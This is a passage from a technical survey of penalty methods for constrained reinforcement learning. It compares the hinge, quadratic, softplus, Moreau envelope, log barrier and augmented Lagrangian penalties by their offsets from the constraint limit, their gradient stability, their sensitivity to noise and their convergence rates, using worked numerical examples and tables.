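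The linear part of the envelope matters only for large violations. With μ = 0.1 and a violation of 5, the quadratic penalty weights the cost gradient by 50, while an envelope with κ = 3 weights it by 3. The envelope avoids huge gradients early in training, but it cannot hold the policy near the limit if the constraint's Lagrange multiplier exceeds κ. The quadratic penalty can match any multiplier if the violation is large enough. Augmented Lagrangian methods add a learned multiplier to the quadratic penalty, so the weight no longer depends on a lasting violation.

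Policy gradient methods have long used quadratic penalties. *Policy Gradients with Variance Related Risk Criteria* (2012) uses one to solve its constrained problem and leaves barrier methods to future work. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Optimization under Uncertainty* (2020) combines a quadratic penalty with tightened constraints, and warns that a large coefficient makes the policy too conservative. Belouadah and colleagues give a similar warning about penalty methods in general.

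These warnings seem to contradict the offset formula, which always predicts a violation. In the 2020 paper, this is because the method squares the violation at every step of every trajectory before averaging, so occasional bad runs incur a penalty even if the average cost is within the limit.

Noise can have a similar effect on a penalty applied to the average cost. Suppose the robot with λ = 0.1 and μ = 1 estimates its cost from batches, with a normally distributed error of standard deviation 1. Some batches overestimate the cost and trigger the penalty even though the policy is safe. If this error is independent of the error in the cost gradient, the robot settles about 0.9 below the limit instead of 0.1 above it. With λ = 2, the noise makes almost no difference because nearly every batch shows a violation.

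### Smoothing the whole objective instead

The envelope can also smooth the entire penalized objective as a function of the policy parameters. If P(θ) = f(θ) + κ max(0, g(θ)) and τ is the smoothing parameter, this envelope is

P_τ(θ) = min over θ′ of P(θ′) + ‖θ′ − θ‖²/(2τ).

The Moreau envelope P_τ has the same minimizers as P. Setting θ′ = θ shows that P_τ is never above P, and because the squared distance is never negative, P_τ is never below the minimum of P. The two functions therefore have the same minimum value, and every minimizer of P also minimizes P_τ. Conversely, if P_τ(θ) equals that minimum, the solution θ′ of the inner problem must minimize P and be at distance zero from θ, so θ also minimizes P.

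In the quadratic example with κ = 3, the slope of P jumps from −2 to +1 at x = 1. With τ = 0.1, the inner minimization returns exactly 1 for every x between 0.8 and 1.1. On that interval the envelope is 2 + 5(x − 1)², which is smooth and has its minimum at the limit, x = 1. Its curvature there is 10, the same as that of the smoothed penalty whose optimum violates the limit by 0.18.

Smoothing the penalty alone removes its kink before the reward is added, whereas smoothing the whole objective keeps the kink in the inner problem, where it can still balance the reward gradient.

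The inner problem is also the envelope's drawback, because computing the gradient, (θ − θ̂)/τ, requires solving it for θ̂. In a CMDP, this means finding the best nearby policy under the original hinge penalty, which is another policy optimization problem with a kink.

### Weak convexity and near-stationarity

The inner problem could have several solutions if P is not convex. Theorists rule this out by assuming that P is weakly convex. A function F is ρ-weakly convex if F(x) + (ρ/2)‖x‖² is convex, which means F can curve downward only by a limited amount. For example, −x² is 2-weakly convex. Any function whose gradient changes at a bounded rate is weakly convex, and so is |x|, whose slope jumps up at 0. The function −|x| is not, because adding a quadratic cannot remove the downward jump in its slope.

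If P is ρ-weakly convex and τ is below 1/ρ, the squared distance outweighs the downward curvature and the inner problem has a single solution. With a hinge penalty, P is weakly convex with constant ρ_f + κρ_g if f and g are weakly convex with constants ρ_f and ρ_g. Liu and Xu show that replacing the hinge with its envelope leaves this constant unchanged. With a quadratic penalty, the constant also depends on the largest possible violation, because the penalty's slope increases with the violation.

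Theorists use the envelope of P mainly to measure progress. An algorithm for a smooth problem can stop when the gradient is small, but this test fails at a kink. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Single-loop Algorithms for Stochastic Non-Convex Optimization with Weakly-Convex Constraints*, illustrate this with |x|, whose slope has size 1 everywhere except at the minimum. An algorithm at x = 0.01 is almost finished, but the slope is still 1. The envelope with τ = 1 has slope 0.01 there.

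A point is nearly ε-stationary if the envelope's gradient there has norm at most ε. By the gradient formula, there is then a point θ̂ within distance τε of it where P has a subgradient of norm at most ε.

Yang, Li and colleagues show that exactness also holds at such points. They assume that wherever a constraint is violated, the average of the hinges, without the coefficient κ, has a slope of at least δ. If κ is large enough, the penalty's slope then exceeds the objective's at any violating point, so the two can't cancel and θ̂ must satisfy every constraint exactly. For instance, if the objective's slope never exceeds 10 and δ = 0.5, any κ comfortably above 20 is enough.

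### The envelope in reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning theorists use the envelope mostly in proofs. *Policy Gradient Algorithms for Robust MDPs with Non-Rectangular Uncertainty Sets* (2023) studies policies that must perform well under the worst of many possible transition probabilities. The worst case can switch abruptly as the policy changes, so the objective has kinks, and the paper uses the envelope to relate approximately stationary policies to approximately optimal ones. *Policy Gradient in Robust MDPs with Global Convergence Guarantee* (2022) does much the same, and *Near-Optimal Policy Identification in Robust Constrained Markov Decision Processes via Epigraph Form* (2024) uses similar lemmas for problems with constraints.

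*Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (2025) also uses the envelope, but only to define near-stationarity. *Almost Sure Convergence Rates of Stochastic Approximation and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses it to smooth a squared norm that tracks an algorithm's progress. None of these papers uses it to smooth a safety penalty.

Published policy optimization methods almost never explicitly use a Moreau envelope to smooth a safety penalty. The closest exception, *Stochastic Policy Gradient Methods in the Uncertain Volatility Model* (Abbas-Turki, Chassagneux and colleagues, 2026), trains a policy with PPO to find the highest price of a financial option consistent with bounds on the volatilities and correlations of the underlying assets. The policy's design enforces the volatility bounds, and a Huber penalty discourages correlations outside theirs.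 Even a small violation matters because the price estimate is a lower bound on the true value only if the final policy respects the bounds. However, these bounds apply to a market model rather than an expected cost.

### How fast stochastic penalty methods converge

The most closely related recent work on constrained policies uses the quadratic penalty. Wolf and colleagues train a policy to visit states and actions as evenly as possible, subject to a constraint such as a cost limit. They prove that after roughly ε⁻⁶ trajectories, the final policy is, in expectation, within ε of both the best objective value and the limit. Halving ε therefore takes about 64 times as many trajectories.

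Their proof assumes a softmax policy with smoothly varying scores, smooth objective and constraint functions, and strong duality. It also assumes that the map from policy parameters to occupancy measures is locally invertible, which is plausible for a table of states and actions but not for a large neural network.

The quadratic penalty's coefficient has to grow as 1/ε, as the offset λ/(2κ) suggests. For λ* = 2 and ε = 0.01, the general analysis of penalty methods requires a coefficient of about 1,300 for the quadratic penalty but only 6 for the hinge. A coefficient of 200 would bring the exact optimum under the quadratic penalty within 0.01 of both the limit and the best objective value. The general analysis requires a larger coefficient because it also covers policies that only approximately minimize the penalized objective.

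The hinge's smaller coefficient doesn't always make it faster. With exact gradients, Wolf and colleagues obtain a rate of about ε⁻² for the quadratic penalty if the objective and constraint are smooth. If they are not, the rate is ε⁻³ with the hinge and ε⁻⁶ with the quadratic penalty. Smoothing the penalty therefore helps in this analysis only when the rest of the problem is smooth. In their grid-world experiment, raising the coefficient from 1 to 100 increased training time from 5,000 to 10,000 epochs and hardly changed the final objective.

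*MoSSP* (Li, Cui and Wang, 2026) combines a quadratic penalty with an envelope of the penalized objective. At each iteration, the method takes one stochastic gradient step toward the solution of the inner problem instead of solving it fully, and uses momentum to average out noise. It finds an approximate first-order solution with about ε⁻⁴ gradient samples, or ε⁻³ with a more elaborate form of momentum and a stronger smoothness assumption. These rates require a nearly feasible starting point; without one, they worsen to ε⁻⁵ and ε⁻⁴.

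MoSSP is still inexact with the envelope, because the envelope preserves the minimizers of an objective whose penalty is already inexact. The penalty coefficient still has to grow as 1/ε. MoSSP also handles only equality constraints and needs their exact values, whereas an agent in a CMDP has to estimate the expected cost from trajectories. Li, Cui and Wang mention safe reinforcement learning as a motivation, but their experiments are on classification.

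The 2025 analyses of smoothed hinges allow noisy constraint values. Liu and Xu smooth the hinge because noise makes its gradient unreliable near the limit. With the envelope, an error of e in the estimate of g changes the weight on the cost gradient by at most κe/ν. Because ν must shrink with ε, e must shrink roughly as ε². Averaging fresh samples at each of ε⁻⁴ steps would then take about ε⁻⁸ constraint values. Liu and Xu reduce this to ε⁻⁶ by correcting the previous estimate on most steps instead of computing a new one from scratch.

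The paper notes that its rates also hold for a softplus. A softplus can leave a margin where the envelope leaves a violation, but the rates don't show this difference because they describe only how the error scales with ε.

Chen and colleagues' method needs about ε⁻⁵ iterations, compared with ε⁻⁶ for the unsmoothed hinge method of Yang, Li and colleagues. One of Chen and colleagues' two algorithms smooths only the hinge and requires smooth constraints, while the other also takes an envelope of the whole objective, which allows constraints with kinks. Both set the length of the smoothed hinge's quadratic section to ε, so the violation at the optimum is a fraction of ε.

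| Source | Penalty | Main condition on the constraints | Result | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wolf and colleagues | Quadratic | Strong duality | Near the global optimum | ε⁻⁶ trajectories |
| Li, Cui and Wang | Quadratic, with an envelope of the objective | Penalty gradient vanishes only at feasible points | First-order solution | ε⁻⁴ or ε⁻³ gradient samples |
| Yang, Li and colleagues | Hinge | Hinge slope at least δ at violating points | Near a first-order solution | ε⁻⁶ iterations |
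| Liu and Xu | Envelope of the hinge | A nearby strictly feasible point exists | Near a first-order solution | ε⁻⁴ gradients, ε⁻⁶ constraint values |
| Chen and colleagues | Envelope of the hinge | Constraint gradients stay independent at violating points | First-order solution, or near one | ε⁻⁵ iterations |

The rates measure different things, so we cannot use them to rank the methods. Only Wolf and colleagues guarantee a result near the global optimum, and their assumptions are the most specific to reinforcement learning.

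Chen and colleagues also tested their method on image recognition for driving, where a model had to improve on one weather condition without getting worse on others. The smoothed hinge gave higher accuracy than a squared hinge, with similar constraint violations. They left out the unsmoothed method because it failed to train the Transformer network. The kink in the unsmoothed hinge may have caused that failure, but so may the method's use of plain gradient steps instead of the adaptive steps common for Transformers.

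Two problems make it hard to apply the smoothed-hinge results to safe policy optimization. First, the proofs assume that samples come from a fixed distribution, but changing a policy changes the trajectories it produces. Liu and Xu's correction compares the same sample at two parameter settings, so an agent would have to reweight old trajectories to use it. Second, the conditions on constraint gradients can fail for softmax policies, whose gradients vanish as they become deterministic. A policy that is almost certain to take an unsafe action may therefore have a cost gradient close to zero, and a moderate penalty coefficient would then not bring it back within the limit quickly.

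## What does each smoothing gain in gradient stability?

Smoothing the hinge can stop training from oscillating across the limit and can make the gradient less sensitive to errors in the cost estimate. Both gains shrink as the penalty's curvature L rises, and so does the offset from the limit. A Moreau envelope leaves a violation of λ/L and a log barrier leaves a margin of λ/L, where λ is the multiplier. A softplus has a smaller offset than either if its coefficient κ is between about 1.02 and 3.8 times λ, and a larger one otherwise.

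### Three measures of stability

A designer can judge gradient stability by the largest constant step size at which training remains stable, the jump in the gradient at the constraint limit, and the variance of the gradient estimate.

If a function's second derivative never exceeds S, a gradient step of size η lowers the function by at least η(1 − ηS/2) times the squared length of the gradient. *Can Stability be Detrimental?* (2024) notes that η = 1/S is the best choice. The guaranteed decrease reaches zero at η = 2/S, and on a quadratic with second derivative S, gradient descent diverges if η is any larger.

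When a penalty φ applies to a constraint value g(θ) with many parameters θ, the second derivatives form a matrix, the Hessian:

∇²φ(g(θ)) = φ″(g) ∇g ∇gᵀ + φ′(g) ∇²g.

The first term of the Hessian, φ″(g)∇g∇gᵀ, has a largest eigenvalue of φ″(g)‖∇g‖², which is at most L‖∇g‖². At the optimum φ′(g) equals λ, so the second term is λ∇²g for every penalty, and the penalties differ mainly in the first term. If ‖∇g‖ = 10, a penalty with L = 10 can add up to 1,000 to the Hessian's largest eigenvalue, and the step size then has to be below 0.002.

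Belouadah and colleagues remove this dependence on ‖∇g‖ by dividing a quadratic penalty by ‖∇g‖², measured at the start of each policy update. The penalty's first Hessian term is then about α, a constant of at most 1, however steep the constraint is. By itself, this penalty would leave a violation of λ‖∇g‖²/α, which is very large for a steep constraint. Their method avoids this by also learning a multiplier.

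The hinge's gradient jumps by κ‖∇g‖ at the constraint limit. A smooth penalty's gradient doesn't jump, but a step that changes g by Δ can still change the weight on the cost gradient by up to LΔ. If one step changes g by more than κ/L, smoothing may make little difference.

### Offsets at equal curvature

The envelope's curvature is L = 1/μ, so its violation μλ is λ/L. The barrier's curvature at a distance s below the limit is 1/(ts²). At the barrier's optimum, s = 1/(tλ), so the curvature is tλ². Setting this to L gives t = L/λ² and a margin of λ/L, the same size as the envelope's violation.

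For the softplus, L = κ/(4μ), so the offset is

u = (κ/4L) log(λ/(κ − λ)).

The offset from the constraint boundary, measured in units of λ/L, depends only on the ratio λ/κ. The policy violates the constraint by 0.26 units at κ = 1.5λ, is exactly on the boundary at κ = 2λ, and satisfies the constraint with a margin of 5.5 units at κ = 10λ.

The table compares the penalties on the earlier problem of minimizing ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, with L = 10.

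| Penalty | Offset | Change in objective (negative is better) | Curvature at the optimum | Largest curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge, κ = 3 | 0 | 0 | kink | kink |
| Moreau envelope, any κ above 2 | 0.182 | −0.347 | 10 | 10 |
| Log barrier, t = 2.025 | −0.222 | +0.469 | 10 | unbounded |
| Softplus, κ = 3 | 0.047 | −0.092 | 9.1 | 10 |
| Softplus, κ = 4 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Softplus, κ = 20 | −0.889 | +2.174 | 4.9 | 10 |

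The comparison favors the barrier because we measure the barrier's curvature only at the optimum. If we did the same for the softplus, its margin at κ = 10λ would fall from 5.5 to 2.0 units. But training usually crosses the limit at some point, and the softplus's curvature is greatest at the limit.

The barrier is the only one of the smooth penalties whose curvature is unbounded near the limit. In the example, its curvature is 10 at the optimum, 40 at half the optimum's distance from the limit, and 4,938 at a distance of 0.01.

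Usmanova and colleagues cap their step size using a local bound on this curvature. For one constraint, the barrier's part of the bound is

(1/t)(10M/s + 8θ²/s²),

where M bounds the constraint's own curvature and θ is its slope in the direction of the step. The 1/s² term vanishes for a step parallel to the limit, so the policy can still move fairly freely along it.

At the same curvature, some smooth functions are closer to the hinge than the softplus is. Samakhoana and Grimmer (2025), in *The Optimal Smoothings of Sublinear Functions and Convex Cones*, find the smooth functions nearest to functions with this kind of kink, and note that log-sum-exp, which extends the softplus to several variables, is not the nearest smooth approximation from above. For the hinge, the nearest one from above is the Moreau envelope moved left by κ/(2L). It differs from the hinge by at most κ²/(8L), and the softplus's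 maximum difference is 39% larger.

Shifting the envelope left changes its offset to (λ − κ/2)/L, which is zero at κ = 2λ, as it is for the softplus. At κ = 20, the margin in the example is 0.727 instead of 0.889, so a better shape helps only a little.

Samakhoana and Grimmer also show that raising the envelope of the Euclidean norm by a constant halves its greatest distance from the norm. The constant doesn't change the gradient, so it doesn't move the optimum.

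With several constraints, the error from smoothing can be largest where two of them meet. In *Exact-Safe MPPI*, Coker and Cui (2026) study robot planners that combine several safety functions, each positive where the robot is safe. An existing method replaces their minimum with the smooth function −(1/ρ) log Σ exp(−ρh_j), which is at least (log k)/ρ too low wherever k functions tie for the minimum. In one example, where a robot has to pass between two obstacles, the exact minimum reaches 0.396 in the gap. With ρ = 1.5, the smooth version is at least 0.462 lower where the two functions tie, so the planner treats the gap as closed. The gap opens only if ρ is above about 1.75, but a larger ρ makes the curvature sharper.

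### Oscillation at the kink

With a constant step size η, gradient descent on the hinge generally doesn't settle at the limit. Suppose g changes one for one with a single parameter, and the reward gradient near the limit is a constant λ. Each step raises g by ηλ below the limit and lowers it by η(κ − λ) above it, so g ends up moving between about −η(κ − λ) and ηλ.

The largest violation is ηλ for any κ. A larger κ makes the policy drop further below the limit after each violation. It also makes violations rarer. The rises and falls have to cancel, so a fraction λ/κ of the iterates are above the limit.

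In the quadratic example with κ = 3 and η = 0.1, the iterates settle into a cycle of 32 steps, with x between about 0.90 and 1.20. *Understanding Gradient Descent on Edge of Stability in Deep Learning* (2022) describes a simpler cycle, in which gradient descent alternates between two points on either side of a kink. The second derivative is zero at both points, so measuring curvature during training would not reveal the kink.

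On the Moreau envelope, gradient descent can settle if the step is small enough. If f has curvature M, the total curvature at the optimum is L + M, so a stable step requires L + M < 2/η. By the earlier lower bound, the violation is at least λ*/(L + M), which is more than

ηλ*/2.

In the example, a step of 0.1 requires L below 19, which leaves a violation of more than 0.1. With L = 9, that step equals 1/(L + M), the best choice under the descent bound. The violation is then 0.2, the same as the hinge's largest overshoot.

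The envelope replaces an oscillating error with a fixed one of similar size. The barrier does much the same, but its fixed error is a safety margin, which must exceed 0.11 for a step at the optimum to be stable when η = 0.1. A softplus with κ = 2λ* avoids both the oscillation and the fixed error, but the designer has to know λ* to set κ.

If the smoothing is too narrow for the step, the policy still oscillates. *Efficient Learning of Differentiable MPC Policies on the GPU* (Zhang, Schwan et al., 2026) gives an example from model predictive control, in which a controller plans six time steps ahead for a moving mass whose acceleration is limited to between −1 and 1. Training adjusts how strongly the controller tries to reach a target position. The training gradient jumps whenever an acceleration limit starts or stops binding.

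With a constant step of 0.1, training stalled on the original problem and on a weakly smoothed one, but with a stronger log barrier it reached the best value, 1.10, from starting values of 0.1 and 10. This is good evidence that smoothing can help training get past a kink. A binding safety limit is a harder case because the policy should stop at the kink.

### Smaller steps, averaging and PPO

Comparing the hinge's oscillation with the envelope's fixed offset is fairest for plain gradient descent with a constant step. *Discrete graphical models* (2020) explains that a shrinking step lets the iterates converge even when the function has a kink. In the example, cutting η from 0.1 to 0.001 shrinks the hinge's oscillation to between about −0.001 and 0.002. The envelope's violation stays the same unless the designer also narrows the smoothing. A run that gradually lowers its learning rate can therefore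 finish closer to the limit with the hinge than with the envelope.

The usual objection to a kinked penalty is slow convergence. According to *Discrete graphical models*, a tenfold gain in precision takes 100 times as many iterations with a kink, compared with 10 times as many for gradient descent on a smooth function. A hinge with κ above λ can do better than this because the penalized objective rises at a definite rate on both sides of the limit. *Bounds on the Distance of Subgradient Trajectories to the Optimal Set* (2026) cites faster methods that exploit such sharp minima. A constant step can also work reasonably well if the run length is known in advance. *Exact convergence rate of the last iterate in subgradient methods* (2023) derives the constant step with the best guarantee for a given number of iterations.

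Averaging the iterates cancels much of the oscillation. With a constant λ, their average is near η(λ − κ/2), the midpoint of the range. This midpoint equals the offset of the shifted envelope with L = 1/η, so averaging over the cycle acts much like smoothing. In the 32-step cycle, the average is x = 1.03, a violation of 0.03, compared with 0.2 at the peak. For a neural network this is only a guide, because the policy with averaged parameters may not have the average cost.

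Adam, an optimizer common in policy optimization, divides each parameter's gradient by a running estimate of its typical size. For the one-parameter hinge, that size is √(λ(κ − λ)) once the policy is oscillating. Ignoring momentum, the largest violation becomes about η√(λ/(κ − λ)), so it depends on the ratio of κ to λ and no longer on the reward scale. Adam can also weaken the benefit of smoothing, because the number it divides by shrinks along with the gradient near a smooth minimum, and the steps may stay too large for the policy to settle.

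PPO's clipping can reduce overshoot at the limit. Stopping an update early once the new policy differs too much from the old one, as Belouadah and colleagues do, can also reduce it. But clipping has kinks of its own, so a smooth penalty doesn't make PPO's whole loss smooth.

The threshold 2/η is also less strict for neural networks than for quadratics. *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* (2021) found that curvature tends to rise during training until it reaches about 2/η and then stays there. After the step size was cut from 2/200 to 2/300, the curvature soon began to rise again. In this state, individual steps may raise the loss, but it can still fall over long periods. Training may therefore tolerate a sharper penalty than the quadratic analysis allows, perhaps by moving to parameters where ‖∇g‖ is smaller.

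Curvature has little effect on some algorithms. *Contextual Bandits with Concave Rewards, and an Application to Fair Ranking* (Do, Dohmatob and colleagues, 2022) maximizes a known concave function of several average rewards, which could include a smoothed cost penalty. At each round, the algorithm follows the function's gradient at the average reward so far, with no step size to tune. Curvature adds only a term proportional to L log(T)/T to the performance bound after T rounds. The sampling error shrinks as 1/√T, so L could grow almost as fast as √T before curvature dominated the bound. The result assumes that actions don't affect later states, so it doesn't carry over directly to a CMDP.

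### How noise affects the gradient

The agent estimates g from a batch of trajectories. Let σ be the standard deviation of the estimate's error, and assume this error is independent of the error in the cost gradient. The hinge gives the cost gradient a weight of κ in batches that seem to violate the limit and zero in the rest.

The policy settles where the average weight is λ, which means that a fraction λ/κ of batches seem to violate the limit. The variance of the weight is then

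λ(κ − λ).

σ doesn't appear in this formula. Larger batches let the policy settle closer to the limit, but the weight still switches between zero and κ just as often. With λ = 2, the weight's standard deviation is 1.4 for κ = 3 and 6 for κ = 20.

A large κ also amplifies errors in the cost gradient. These errors add variance in proportion to the average squared weight, which is κλ for the hinge and λ² for a steady weight of λ. With κ = 20 and λ = 2, they add ten times as much variance under the hinge as under the steady weight.

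The noise itself smooths the hinge when averaged over many batches. If the errors are normally distributed, the average weight closely follows the slope of a softplus with width 0.63σ. Deliberate smoothing much narrower than this hardly changes the average gradient. The noise also shifts the point where the policy settles, an error separate from the offset that a smoothed penalty causes.

With the softplus or the envelope, the weight's standard deviation is at most Lσ. For the envelope, dividing Lσ by the average weight λ gives

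relative noise = σ / violation.

Suppose a robot has a cost limit of 25, λ = 2 and σ = 1. Keeping the noise in the weight to a quarter of the weight's average requires a violation of 4, so the robot's cost settles at 29. With 16 times as many trajectories per batch, σ falls to 0.25 and a violation of 1 is enough. A softplus can reduce the noise without this violation if κ is close to 2λ.

Smoothing helps much less when the noise is wide compared with the smoothed region. With λ = 2, L = 10 and κ = 3, the standard deviation of the envelope's weight is about 0.5 when σ = 0.05, but about 1.1 when σ = 0.2, which is not far below the hinge's 1.4.

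At the same curvature, the barrier and the envelope respond similarly to small errors in the cost estimate, but large errors affect the barrier far more. With L = 10 and λ = 2, the barrier's optimum is 0.2 below the limit. Overestimating the cost by 0.1 doubles the weight from 2 to 4, and overestimating it by 0.19 raises the weight to 40. With normally distributed errors, the weight has infinite variance, whereas the hinge's weight never exceeds κ. Usmanova and colleagues call their barrier method "very sensitive to the noise", and the number of trajectories it needs rises steeply near the limit.

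### Log barriers and randomized smoothing

*On the Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Smoothed Model Predictive Control* (Pfrommer, Padmanabhan and colleagues, 2024) compares a log barrier with randomized smoothing, the averaging over random displacements that Norkin and colleagues apply to a penalized objective. Pfrommer and colleagues wanted a neural network to imitate a model predictive controller for a linear system. The exact controller's output is a piecewise linear function of the state, with a kink wherever the set of binding constraints changes. Even for their two-dimensional test system, this function has 261 pieces.

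The controller was smoothed either by adding random displacements of size σ to the state or by adding a log barrier with weight η = 1/t to the planning problem. In the table, d measures how far the constraints move the solution from the unconstrained one, and all rates omit constants. The last column gives the curvature needed to stay within ε of the exact controller.

| Smoothing and analysis | Distance from the exact controller | Curvature bound | Curvature for distance ε |
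|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized smoothing | σ | 1/σ | 1/ε |
| Log barrier, original analysis | √η | 1/η² | 1/ε⁴ |
| Log barrier, later analysis, d = 0 | √η | 1/√η | 1/ε |
| Log barrier, later analysis, d > 0, one direction | η/d | d/η | 1/ε |

*Improved Sample Complexity of Imitation Learning for Barrier Model Predictive Control* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, gives the improved rates. It bounds the curvature by a multiple of 1/(√(η + d²) − d) and shows that the error shrinks at the matching rate in one direction, which the binding constraints determine. In other directions, the general error bound is still √η. The margin in the quadratic example has the same form, √(1 + 1/t) − 1.

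No smoothing method can improve on the 1/ε rate at a kink. The follow-up proves that if the slope jumps by J, keeping the smoothed function within a small distance ε of the original requires a curvature of at least J²/(144ε). For the hinge, J = κ, and Samakhoana and Grimmer's result implies a sharper bound of κ²/(16ε).

The barrier has other advantages over randomized smoothing for control. The follow-up shows that, for any η, the barrier's controller is never steeper than the steepest possible linear piece of the exact controller. Randomized smoothing can violate constraints on the state, and heavy smoothing can flatten the controller until it no longer stabilizes the system. For example, if the state doubles at every step unless the controller acts, averaging over very wide displacements reduces the control to almost zero, and the state keeps growing.

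Pfrommer and colleagues tested both methods on a moving mass with limited acceleration. They trained networks on 20 or 50 trajectories of 20 steps each, with five random seeds. At equal smoothness, networks that imitated the barrier controller made smaller errors, especially under heavy smoothing.

The experiment measured how closely each network followed its own smoothed controller, not the exact one. It shows that barrier controllers are easier to imitate, but not how much smoothing reduces performance. The controller was also given its exact constraints, so it avoided the noisy cost estimates that make a barrier hard to use in reinforcement learning.

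## Can exactness be recovered without the kink?

In theory, exactness can be recovered without the kink. An augmented Lagrangian shifts a smooth penalty by a learned multiplier, and its optimum is exactly on the limit once the multiplier is correct. C-TRPO reaches the same optimum with a barrier that recedes as the policy approaches the limit. Both methods are harder to run than a fixed penalty and are sensitive to noisy cost estimates. Simpler corrections either rely on a guess of the optimal multiplier λ* or bring back the sharp curvature that the smoothing removed.

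### Tightening the limit

A designer who can predict the offset can cancel it by entering a different limit. Suppose a Moreau envelope with μ = 1 lets a robot with λ* = 2 settle at a cost of 27 when the true limit is 25. If the designer enters a limit of 23, the robot settles at 25. For a softplus of the same width with κ = 3, the limit to enter is 24.3. Changing the limit shifts the penalty so that its slope at the true limit equals λ*. The curvature stays the same, so training is as stable as before.

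The correction's accuracy depends on the estimate of λ, and with the envelope, the remaining offset is μ times the error in that estimate. If the estimate is 2 but the true multiplier is 3, the robot settles at 26. If the true multiplier is 1, it settles at 24.

A log barrier needs the opposite correction. With t = 1 and λ = 2, its optimum is 0.5 below the limit, so the designer would raise the limit to 25.5. The barrier then allows any cost below 25.5, so its optimum is no longer guaranteed to be safe. Loosening the limit for a barrier is therefore riskier than tightening it for an envelope.

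### Shrinking the smoothing during training

Annealing starts with wide smoothing and narrows it during training. The slope of an envelope at the limit is zero at every width, so it never equals λ*. But the optimum approaches the limit as μ shrinks, because its offset from the limit is μλ.

As annealing lowers μ, the curvature 1/μ grows at the same rate as the violation shrinks. In the earlier example of minimizing ½(x − 3)² subject to x ≤ 1, reducing the violation to 0.001 requires a curvature of about 2,000, and gradient descent is then stable only with steps below 0.001. A plain hinge overshoots by only about 0.002 at that step size, so annealing has almost no advantage over it by the end of the run. Annealing helps more earlier in the run, when wide smoothing allows large steps.

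Narrow smoothing also requires larger batches, because an envelope's relative noise grows as the violation shrinks. Cutting the violation from 4 to 0.04 at the same relative noise takes 10,000 times as many trajectories per batch.

### Learning the shift with an augmented Lagrangian

The augmented Lagrangian also tightens the limit, but it learns by how much. If λ_k is the current estimate of the multiplier and L the curvature, its penalty is

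(L/2) [ max(0, g + λ_k/L)² − (λ_k/L)² ].

This is a quadratic penalty that starts λ_k/L below the limit, minus a constant. Its slope is max(0, λ_k + Lg), which equals λ_k at the limit, so the optimum is on the limit when λ_k = λ*. *How Does the Lagrangian Guide Safe Reinforcement Learning through Diffusion Models?* (2026) also notes that the whole term is zero at the constrained optimum if the multiplier is optimal, so using it doesn't change the best attainable value.

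After minimizing the penalized objective, the method sets the next multiplier to the slope at the point it has reached:

λ_{k+1} = max(0, λ_k + Lg).

The multiplier rises when the constraint is violated and falls when it is satisfied with a margin. In the quadratic example, the offset is u = (2 − λ_k)/(L + 1). The table starts from λ_0 = 0, where the penalty is an ordinary quadratic.

| Multiplier updates | Multiplier, L = 1 | Offset, L = 1 | Multiplier, L = 10 | Offset, L = 10 |
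|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.182 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1.818 | 0.017 |
| 2 | 1.5 | 0.25 | 1.983 | 0.0015 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 0.125 | 1.998 | 0.0001 |

Each update divides the offset by L + 1, so the curvature L affects only how quickly the offset shrinks. The updates converge to the exact optimum even with L = 1, whereas a fixed quadratic penalty with L = 1 would leave a permanent violation of 1.

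The quadratic term also fixes a problem with the plain Lagrangian. In the linear example, minimizing −2x subject to x ≤ 1, the plain Lagrangian with the optimal multiplier has the same value at every x. With the same multiplier, the augmented version has slope L(x − 1) near the limit, so x = 1 is its only minimum. The augmented version also finds that multiplier in one update. Starting from λ_0 = 0, the violation is 2/L, and adding L times the violation gives λ_1 = 2.

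The table assumes that each minimization finishes before the multiplier changes. Lu, Lin and colleagues (2026) show in *Augmented Lagrangian Method for Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* that, with the curvature fixed, it is enough to solve the k-th subproblem to within a multiple of 1/k². After about ε⁻² multiplier updates, the policy is within ε of both the best return and the limit. This guarantee covers the final policy, whereas many primal-dual guarantees cover only a policy drawn at random from those seen in training, which may violate the limit badly.

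The proof relies on each subproblem being concave in the occupancy measure. In the tabular setting, Lu and colleagues' method needs about ε⁻⁶ policy gradient evaluations in total. They warn that a very large penalty parameter makes the subproblems ill-conditioned. In simulated robot tasks, where the theory does not apply, their method performed about as well as PPO-Lagrangian and CPO.

### Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization

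*Augmented Proximal Policy Optimization for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Dai, Ji and colleagues, 2023) combines this penalty with PPO's clipped estimates of reward and cost. Its method, APPO, uses the multiplier update given above and also raises the curvature L during training. Raising L reduces the violation, which near the optimum is roughly (λ* − λ_k)/L. In the quadratic example with λ_0 = 0 and L = 10, this formula gives 0.2, close to the true 0.182.

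Dai and colleagues prove that above some finite curvature, their problem has the same feasible optimal solutions as the constrained one. Their problem also optimizes over the multiplier, so the theorem does not make the penalty exact while the multiplier is still wrong, whereas a hinge is exact for any κ above λ*.

APPO's pseudocode changes the multiplier after every minibatch, long before the policy has minimized the current objective, so the multiplier can overshoot. In the quadratic example, suppose x starts at the unconstrained optimum x = 3, with λ_0 = 0 and L = 10, and takes one gradient step of size 0.01 between multiplier updates. The multiplier climbs to 47, more than 20 times λ*, before x returns to the limit, and then drives x to 1.14 below the limit. Solving each subproblem fully from the same start would have left a violation of 0.017 after one update.

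The starting values therefore matter more in training than in the exact theory. A user of APPO has to choose the initial multiplier, the initial curvature and the factor by which the curvature grows. Zhang and colleagues, who proposed P3O, say the main practical difficulty with primal-dual methods is their sensitivity to the multiplier's initial value and learning rate. Dai and colleagues dispute this for APPO and report stable results over a wide range of settings.

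The rule for raising the curvature L looks fragile when cost estimates are noisy. APPO multiplies L by a fixed factor whenever its measure of constraint error exceeds 1/L. For one constraint, this measure is the size of the estimated g, except that a safety margin larger than λ_k/L counts as λ_k/L. If a policy is exactly on its limit, with λ_k = 2, L = 10 and a normally distributed cost error of standard deviation 1, the threshold is 0.1 and about 92% of batches exceed it. Each increase in L lowers the threshold, and the printed algorithm sets no cap on L.

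Despite these problems, APPO did well in its paper's tests. On all eight tasks, its mean cost ended 1% to 30% below the limit, and its reward was the highest or nearly the highest among the methods that met the limit. But the confidence intervals are wide. On Car Button, where the limit was 25, the cost was 23.9 ± 52.3.

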